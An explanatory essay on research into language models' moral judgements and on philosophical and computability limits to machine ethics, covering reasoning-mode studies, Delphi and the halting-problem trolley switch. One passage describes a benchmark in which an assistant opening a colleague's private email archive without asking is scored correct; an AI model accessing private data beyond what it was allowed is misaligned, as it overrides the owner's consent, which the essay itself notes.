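Reasoning before answering usually doesn't change a language model's moral verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off (for one model, turned down to a minimum instead of off). Reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of a model's yes-or-no verdicts. It changed the ethical theory the model said it was using in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since a model's answers to the same question in the same mode also varied in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

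The models disagreed about 21 of the scenarios when they answered instantly. When they reasoned first, the average number of pairs of models that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but the models also disagreed about four scenarios on which they had been unanimous. Madur says that the improvement wouldn't remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. With reasoning, three models also answered more consistently when details such as nationality or religion changed, but the test had only ten sets of cases, and two of these models improved by only one set.

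The effects may be small partly because the reasoning settings only loosely control how much models reason. Madur's models wrote between 33 and 2,639 reasoning tokens on average. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that raising the effort setting hardly changed how much models wrote on arithmetic problems. It concludes that the setting works more as an upper limit, and that training largely determines how much thought each problem gets. Another possible reason is that models decide early. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning made models more honest, but that they reached their final answer long before they finished reasoning. With Gemini 3 Flash, the size of the reasoning budget made almost no difference.

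Reasoning has larger effects when a model's first choice conflicts with something it already accepts. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied two small open models, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B, that sometimes acted against their own moral judgement. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices towards that judgement. An equally long task unrelated to morality helped less, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the effect. In OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect.

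*HarvestBench* (2026) tested whether models acting as agents would give something up to avoid driving over animals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a moral instruction, increasing its reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,000 tokens reduced the share of animals it drove over from 8.3% to 2.7%. The larger budget had no such effect without the instruction or on Claude Opus 4.8. Across models, the amount of reasoning didn't predict how many animals they spared.

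These results fit the idea that thinking has value only when it can change the choice. Haiku was following its instruction imperfectly, so it could gain from further thought. More reasoning can also shift models towards comparing consequences. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), several models put protecting a particular subject first less often when they reasoned more, though the pattern varied between models.

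Few of these studies can show that the new choices are better, because they measure change or agreement without an independent standard of what is right. More reasoning doesn't reliably make verdicts stable either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B, a model whose long chains of reasoning often backtrack, reversed 26.9% of its verdicts after superficial changes to the question, compared with 12.9% to 21.2% for the other models. More reasoning also doesn't seem to help much with predicting people. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), greater reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests of working out what others believe and want.

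### Simulating an agreement

The question of when to think harder also arises for contractualists, who hold that people should act on principles or agreements that everyone affected could accept. Ideally, all those people would negotiate together, but this is seldom possible. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should choose among substitutes that take less computation. A system could simulate the negotiation, work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that earlier negotiations produced.

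They suggest measuring an agreement by multiplying together everyone's gains from it, following John Nash's work on bargaining. Suppose one arrangement gives the patient 8 units and her daughter 1, while another gives them 4 and 3. The first has the higher sum, 9 against 7, but the second has the higher product, 12 against 8. Multiplying favours agreements in which everyone gains at least a moderate amount. The system should pick the method with the highest expected product minus a penalty for the resources it uses.

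If a simple rule leads to the first arrangement at no cost, and simulating a negotiation leads to the second at a cost of 5, the rule is better by 8 to 7. But this result depends on the units. If we count in half-units, every gain and cost doubles. The products become 32 and 48 and the cost becomes 10, so the simulation is better by 38 to 32. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible version of their idea, and someone would have to choose the units before a machine could use it.

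Their experiment used a simpler test. They told four models to apply a rule if a case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. Across 240 cases about AI agents, they compared this with telling the models to always use rules, telling them to always simulate a negotiation, and giving them no guidance. In one case, a project will fail unless an assistant opens an old work email in a colleague's private archive. The colleague is away and can't be reached, and the project's success would protect her job too.

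Always following rules used few tokens but gave many answers the researchers counted as wrong in cases like this. Always simulating a negotiation was almost perfectly accurate but used the most tokens. Letting the model choose its method fell between the two on both measures, with accuracy still high. It helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

The researchers set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, so the accuracy figures measure how well the models' answers matched a contractualist standard. The instructions for simulating a negotiation told the models to use much the same test. The correct answer was to break the rule in all 120 hard cases and to keep it in all 120 easy ones, so a model could have scored perfectly just by checking whether the benefit was large and the harm small. Real cases are less clear-cut, and judging that a colleague would probably have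 agreed is not the same as asking them.

Under the test, the care robot would respect a patient's refusal of a vitamin without further reasoning, but if she suddenly refused a heart drug, it would simulate a discussion between her, her daughter and her doctor. The robot first has to recognise which kind of case it is in. If the daughter has already given her mother the tablet, the refusal may look exactly like yesterday's, in which case the robot will apply the same rule.

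## Can ethics be reduced to an algorithm?

People who ask whether an algorithm could do ethics may have any of four claims in mind:

- Computability: some algorithm gives the right verdict in every case.
- Feasibility: some algorithm gives the right verdict in every case within the time and memory of a real machine.
- Codifiability: a finite set of principles states what morality requires, and nobody needs further judgement to apply them.
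- Matching: a machine can judge moral questions as well as a person with good judgement.

Chess shows that some of these claims can be true when others are false. The best move is codifiable, because one sentence can define it as the move from which a player can force the best result. It is also computable, because a program could find it by going through every possible continuation. But no computer could finish that search, and no known method of finding the best move is feasible in every position. Chess programs nevertheless beat the best human players.

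A codifiable principle may not be computable. "Never install software that will one day freeze" is a finite principle, but no algorithm can apply it correctly to every program, because the halting problem is undecidable.

Ethics can be computable in a trivial sense. Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts settle what is right in any situation. These facts have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations. If each combination has a right verdict, a table of all the verdicts exists in the mathematical sense, and a program that looks up the answer in it is an algorithm. Nobody could fill in the table, so its existence doesn't help a designer. Computability is only in doubt if the number of possible cases is unlimited or if some cases have no right verdict.

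### Rules that keep needing exceptions

The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that ethics can't be codified. He held that however carefully people write a moral code, they will meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to them. This can happen even if they haven't changed their minds, because the code may never have captured what they thought.

Suppose a care home adopts the rule "never hide medicine in food". The rule seems wrong for a patient with severe dementia who spits out every tablet, so the staff add an exception for patients who can't understand the decision, if the family and doctor agree. Then they meet a patient who said years ago that she would rather go without treatment than be tricked into it. They add an exception for earlier wishes, but the next patient wrote hers before a much better drug existed.

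One objection to McDowell is that good people treat similar cases alike, so they must be following some rule even if they can't state it. McDowell answered with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and gets as far as 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists he is still doing the same thing. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. People can rely on each other to continue the series because they share ways of learning and responding. McDowell argued that if even adding 2 depends on this, people can be consistent in ethics without following a code.

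This argument removes one reason for believing in a hidden code, but it doesn't prove that no program could give the same verdicts as a good person. A pocket calculator continues the number series correctly without interpreting anything. The claim that exceptions to the rules will never end is also a prediction, and it may be false for a narrow task.

*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses the allocation of donated kidneys as an example. The principle "make as many transplants as possible" often leaves several equally good sets of matches. Designers might break the tie in favour of patients in better general health, then find that this disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. Awad and colleagues propose revising and retesting the principles until they fit the judgements people hold after reflection. Nobody can be sure that this process will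 end, but a hospital could reach rules it is content to use.

### When a reason stops being a reason

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. He supports it with holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from a friend is a reason to return it to him, but it is no longer a reason if the friend turns out to have stolen the book from a library.

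Similarly, if a story would make the care robot's patient laugh, that is usually a reason to tell it. But if the story makes fun of another resident who can hear it, the patient's laughter may make things worse.

Holism is a problem for a machine that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights. With twenty yes-or-no features, such a machine needs twenty weights. If the importance of each feature can depend on all the others, a machine may need a separate value for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations.

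But holism is compatible with finite principles. The principle "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" covers the library book, for example. To refute codifiability, a particularist also has to show that the list of such conditions never ends. Examples are unlikely to show this, because the person giving one usually states the condition that makes the difference, and that condition could be added to a principle.

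Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. If right acts had nothing in common except being right, the examples would give no guidance about new acts, and nobody could learn the word. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that right acts must share a pattern that doesn't consist of moral facts.

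A particularist can accept that moral judgements follow a pattern and still deny that anyone could write it down as principles. Similarly, most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. The argument for such a pattern is therefore better evidence that a machine could learn to make moral judgements than that a philosopher could write a complete moral code.

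### Autonomous weapons and trained networks

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that because no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, even a sophisticated robot can't replicate it. In their view, such judgement takes abilities that robots can't have, such as moral imagination or perceiving a fact as a moral consideration. They concluded that it would be morally problematic to replace a soldier's judgement with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

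The inference from "no list of rules can capture morality" to "no robot can act morally" is doubtful, because it uses "rule" in two senses. A neural network follows rules about which numbers to multiply and add, but none of them is a moral principle such as "do not fire on medics". Training adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs fit the examples, and nobody has to state the principle behind those examples. Awad and colleagues define "algorithm" broadly enough to include processes that learn from data. On this definition, an algorithm could reach the same verdicts as a good soldier even if McDowell is right that morality can't be codified.

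McDowell and Dancy denied that ethics can be codified in principles that people could read and use to explain a verdict to a person it affected. The network's billions of numbers don't meet that description. They could still be called a finite set of principles, and in that sense ethics is codifiable if it is computable.

None of this shows that anyone can build a weapon with good judgement. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also have an objection that doesn't depend on codifiability. They argue that even if a machine's decisions were as good as a human's, it would not make them for the right reasons. A soldier who spares civilians only to save ammunition does the right thing, but most people would think less of him for his reason. This objection matters much less if we only want fewer civilians to die.

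### The engineer and the railway switch

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) argues against computability with a variation on the trolley problem. An engineer who used to be a villain, but says she has reformed, delivers the software for an automatic railway switch with its complete source code. The software might contain a trap that sends a trolley towards some workers on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. A robot has to check the code and decide whether to detain her. It must eventually release her if the software is safe, and keep her in custody if there is a trap.

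The robot has all the facts, nothing happens by chance, and one of its two choices is right. Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm always finds the right choice. They show how to turn any instance of the halting problem into switch software:

1. Take any program and an input for it. The question is whether the program ever stops.
2. Write switch software that counts the signals it has received and runs the program for that many steps.
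3. If the program has stopped by then, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it operates the switch normally.

If the program stops after a million steps, the switch works for any sequence of fewer than a million signals and kills the workers on longer ones. If the program never stops, the switch is always safe. A robot that could always identify safe switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The result holds even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software is fast, because the running time of the software in this example grows only in proportion to the number of signals.

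The robot could try longer and longer sequences of signals, which would eventually reveal any trap. But if the software is safe, the robot would keep testing forever and never release an innocent woman.

Englert and colleagues prove that no single program is correct for all switch software. For any particular piece of software, though, either a program that always prints "release" or one that always prints "detain" is correct.

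*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem to question whether a machine would reach a decision at all. It holds that a moral agent must be able to make new decisions in every situation and in the time available, and argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could establish with certainty that an artificial agent will always do so. In its example of a military drone and human shields, it claims that a human operator would always reach a decision.

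This argument is weaker because an engineer can prove that a particular program always finishes. If the care robot uses at most 1,000 operations to score each of its four options and then picks the highest-scoring one, it will always reach a decision. A neural network of fixed size also does a fixed number of calculations for each output, and a designer can limit the number of outputs.

### Time limits and finite memory

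A deadline ensures that a robot decides, but not that it decides correctly. It therefore answers the objection in the 2024 essay but not the one from Englert and colleagues, who deliberately give the robot unlimited time. They point out that a limit on how long it may detain an innocent person would only make its task harder.

A limit on the *software* changes the problem more. If the railway resets the switch after every 40 on-or-off signals, the question becomes decidable, because a computer can test every possible sequence. There are about 2.2 trillion sequences of up to 40 signals, and a computer that tested a billion a second would finish in 37 minutes. With a limit of 100 signals, the same test would take about 80 trillion years.

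Real computers also have finite memory. A switch controller with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A robot could in principle examine every state the controller can reach and see whether any of them sends the trolley the wrong way. So the halting problem doesn't make the answer uncomputable for real machines. But the answer may still be infeasible to compute, because checking every state would take far too long and no shortcut works for all software.

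### Being right in most cases

A robot that was right about nearly all software might be good enough. Englert and colleagues leave open whether such a robot is possible, and note that "most" has no obvious meaning when there are infinitely many programs. In a language that allows comments, for example, each program has infinitely many copies that differ only in their comments, so the proportion of hard cases depends on how one counts the copies.

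Most engineers write software that they and their colleagues can understand, so hard cases may seldom arise on a railway by accident. But the engineer in the example may be a villain, and a villain would choose one on purpose.

The robot can guard against a trap in the software by asking for more than the code. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that the software meets the specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a computer can check one quickly. If the specification forbids sending trolleys towards workers, a robot that accepts only software with a valid proof will never install a trap. It will also reject some safe software, because no reliable system of proof can prove every safe program safe.

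The thought experiment gives the robot only two options. In practice, it could let the engineer go home and not install her software, which would be much better than detaining her until somebody found a proof.

Englert and colleagues worry that governments could misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon as provably unavoidable. This would be a poor excuse, because the theorem implies that any such system will be wrong about some possible program, but not that a particular mistake was unavoidable or that anyone had to deploy the weapon.

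### Would a person do better?

Englert and colleagues do not say how well a human guard would do in the robot's place. If a computer could in principle simulate human reasoning, the theorem applies to people too. If not, people might be able to do things no algorithm can, but there is little sign that they can solve the halting problem.

Suppose the engineer's software is a short program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and sends the trolley towards the workers if it finds one. The software is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. A human guard could still decide whether to release the engineer, and so could a robot with a timer, but neither would know whether the decision was right.

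The halting problem can also prevent a theory's standard of value from being computed in every case. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, discusses proposals to base ethics on logical depth, which measures how long a computer would take to reproduce something from its shortest description. No algorithm can calculate this for every object, because confirming that a description is the shortest requires determining which shorter programs never finish. Zenil regards uncomputable frameworks as desirable, since they give people an open-ended direction, and suggests using restricted versions for immediate choices. One problem he notes with logical depth is that mining Bitcoin increases it through an enormous amount of computation, but wastes electricity without any evident benefit.

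### Stenseke's perfect moral machines

Stenseke concludes from his survey of hardness results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". His reasons include the number of possible plans, uncertain causes, other agents' strategies, logic, learning and the meaning of rules.

The conclusion is sound if a perfect machine has to find the best answer to every possible input, although some of the support for it depends on P ≠ NP. The conclusion also depends on what morality requires, because a machine whose only duty was to avoid acts on a short list could check its plans against that list. A machine might still match good human judgement, since no nurse finds the best answer to every possible input either.

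Stenseke also proposes the moral tractability thesis, which uses tractability to inform research on human morality. If people's moral thinking has to be tractable, psychologists can reject any account of it that requires an impossibly long calculation. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a judgement made in one second can involve at most about a thousand successive steps, however many neurons work in parallel. A nurse who sees at once that a patient's refusal is confused can't be comparing a billion plans one after another.

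The thesis is more controversial in moral philosophy. Stenseke suggests that tractability might limit the problems we can reasonably expect someone following a moral theory to solve. This fits the principle, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can". According to this argument, if nobody can find the best of a billion billion plans, nobody is obligated to, and a theory that requires it is mistaken.

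An act utilitarian can reply that the theory requires people to do the best act, not to find it by calculation. Suppose a clerk needs medicine from a safe but doesn't know the six-digit combination. She can open it in the sense that she is able to press any six digits, but not in the sense that she knows which ones to press. In the first sense, the robot can carry out the best plan even if it can't find it, so the principle doesn't excuse the robot. The second sense is more natural when we give advice or decide whom to blame.

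Some philosophers reject the principle that "ought" implies "can". A man who gambles away the money he owes can't repay it when it's due, but many people would say he still ought to. Others reply that he did wrong earlier, when he gambled. By the same reasoning, if a robot can't compare its options in time, the blame may lie with the manufacturer that gave it a cheap processor rather than with the robot.

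The hardness results also apply only to the worst case. Even if "ought" does imply "can", they don't by themselves excuse a robot from finding the best option in an easier case.

### Limits that more computing would not remove

Miles Brundage had discussed the computational limits of moral machines more informally in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014). He concluded that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it. A machine may have too little knowledge or computing power for its situation. It may face a dilemma in which every option sacrifices something important. The morality its designers gave it may be wrong, or people may lose their understanding or control of it.

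Only the first of these problems would become easier with a faster computer. If the designers of a care robot wrongly decided that patients' privacy doesn't matter, a faster processor would only help the robot invade their privacy more efficiently. Brundage added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society, partly because somebody can always build a machine without it.

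### Delphi and 1.7 million judgements

A machine that only has to match human judgement can learn from examples. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. Most of the judgements came from educated white Americans paid to answer questions online. Delphi takes a phrase such as "ignoring a phone call" and replies with a short verdict, in this case "it is rude".

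Delphi matched the crowdworkers on 92.8% of the judgements it had not seen in training. GPT-3 matched them on 60.2%, or 82.8% when its instructions included examples, and GPT-4 matched them on 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues infer that language models need explicit moral teaching. But examples raised GPT-3's score by over 22 percentage points, which suggests that much of the gap arose because Delphi had been trained on the same collection of judgements, and so on the crowdworkers' way of labelling, while the GPT models had not. Both GPT models are also several years old.

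Delphi's verdicts depend on context. Without being given a principle about bears, it classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Fixed weights could also produce these three verdicts if saving a child counted for more than the bear's life and pleasing a child counted for less. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test the effect of added details. Each detail moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, but the size of the change matched in only 74.5% of cases.

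Delphi was 86.9% accurate when trained on only 0.1% of the training data. This fits Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument that a learner can pick up a pattern from a limited number of examples, although Delphi had learned a great deal from ordinary text before that training. The result doesn't show what the pattern is, because the network doesn't contain a readable list of principles.

Its failures are easier to describe:

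- Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with about 6% of those about groups such as poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%.
- Delphi judged it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.
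- It could misjudge unusual questions that few people would get wrong, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.
- Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the public version found it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion.

Jiang and colleagues also built a version that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It breaks a question into parts, judges each part in several ways, and looks for the final verdict that causes the fewest contradictions. This version did 3.7% better than Delphi alone on questions that were morally extreme or designed to trick it, and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. Written principles can therefore correct some mistakes of learned judgement, but they can also slightly worsen results where that judgement was already good.

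### Agreement and correctness

How often a machine agrees with people doesn't determine how often it is right, because people can be wrong. Suppose the crowdworkers' verdicts are right 90% of the time (an illustrative figure), and each question has two possible answers, one of them right. A machine that matches the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time disagrees with them on 7.2% of questions. If all those disagreements correct the crowdworkers' mistakes, the machine is right 97.2% of the time. If they are all new mistakes, it is right 82.8% of the time.

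Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes what people think and is not an authority on what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to an earlier version of the project, argues that a model that generates moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. A researcher who only describes people's views can report that 60% accept something and 40% don't, but a reply of "it's okay" endorses one of those views, and users may take it as advice.

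Newer tests of language models often rely on agreement too. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared model verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' or experts' answers. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information.

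In seven of the papers, people compared answers from models and humans, usually without knowing which were which. In several of these, they rated the models' moral reasoning at least as highly as the humans'. This is some evidence that models can match human moral reasoning, but it comes from short written cases. In Kilov and colleagues' tests, the models no longer outperformed the public when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details.

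A group's majority opinion can also be inconsistent, in which case no consistent machine can match all of it. Suppose three nurses agree that they should respect a refusal if, and only if, the patient is competent and nobody has put pressure on her. They judge one patient like this:

| | Is she competent? | Is she free from pressure? | Respect her refusal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
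| Nurse B | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each nurse is consistent, but the majority's three answers together break the rule every nurse accepts. A care robot that matched the majority on every question would judge that she was competent and free from pressure, yet still override her refusal. Snoswell and colleagues cite this kind of problem as a reason not to treat combined opinions as the truth.

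They suggest testing instead whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives good reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. This seems closer to what we mean by good judgement in a nurse, whom we don't expect to agree with the public 92.8% of the time. Reasonableness is also harder to measure. For example, none of the papers they surveyed tested whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

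### What would make a verdict right?

How much a machine's agreement with human moral judgments proves depends on what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, agreement is evidence that the machine is right only to the extent that the people are reliable judges. A machine trained on the opinions of slave owners in 1800 might have matched them perfectly and been badly wrong about slavery.

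Relativists hold that what is right depends on a society's standards. If they are correct, agreement with the relevant group could come close to proving that a verdict is right, but someone would have to choose the group. Delphi's answer about eating with the left hand may be right by the standards of the Americans who trained it and wrong by those of the people at the table in India.

Others think that the right verdicts are those people would reach after reflecting on their judgements and principles together. John Rawls, the philosopher whose work inspired Delphi, first suggested looking for patterns in people's judgements and later argued that principles should also correct those judgements. On this view, crowdworkers' quick answers are a starting point. Nobody has a dataset of the answers they would give after full reflection, so a machine can't learn directly from those answers or be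 scored against them.

Error theorists believe that people mean to state facts when they make moral claims, but that there are no moral facts. If this is true, no act is right or wrong, so no algorithm could give the correct moral verdict in every case, even with unlimited computing power. A machine could still predict what a good nurse would say about a patient's refusal of treatment, and a hospital might want it to.
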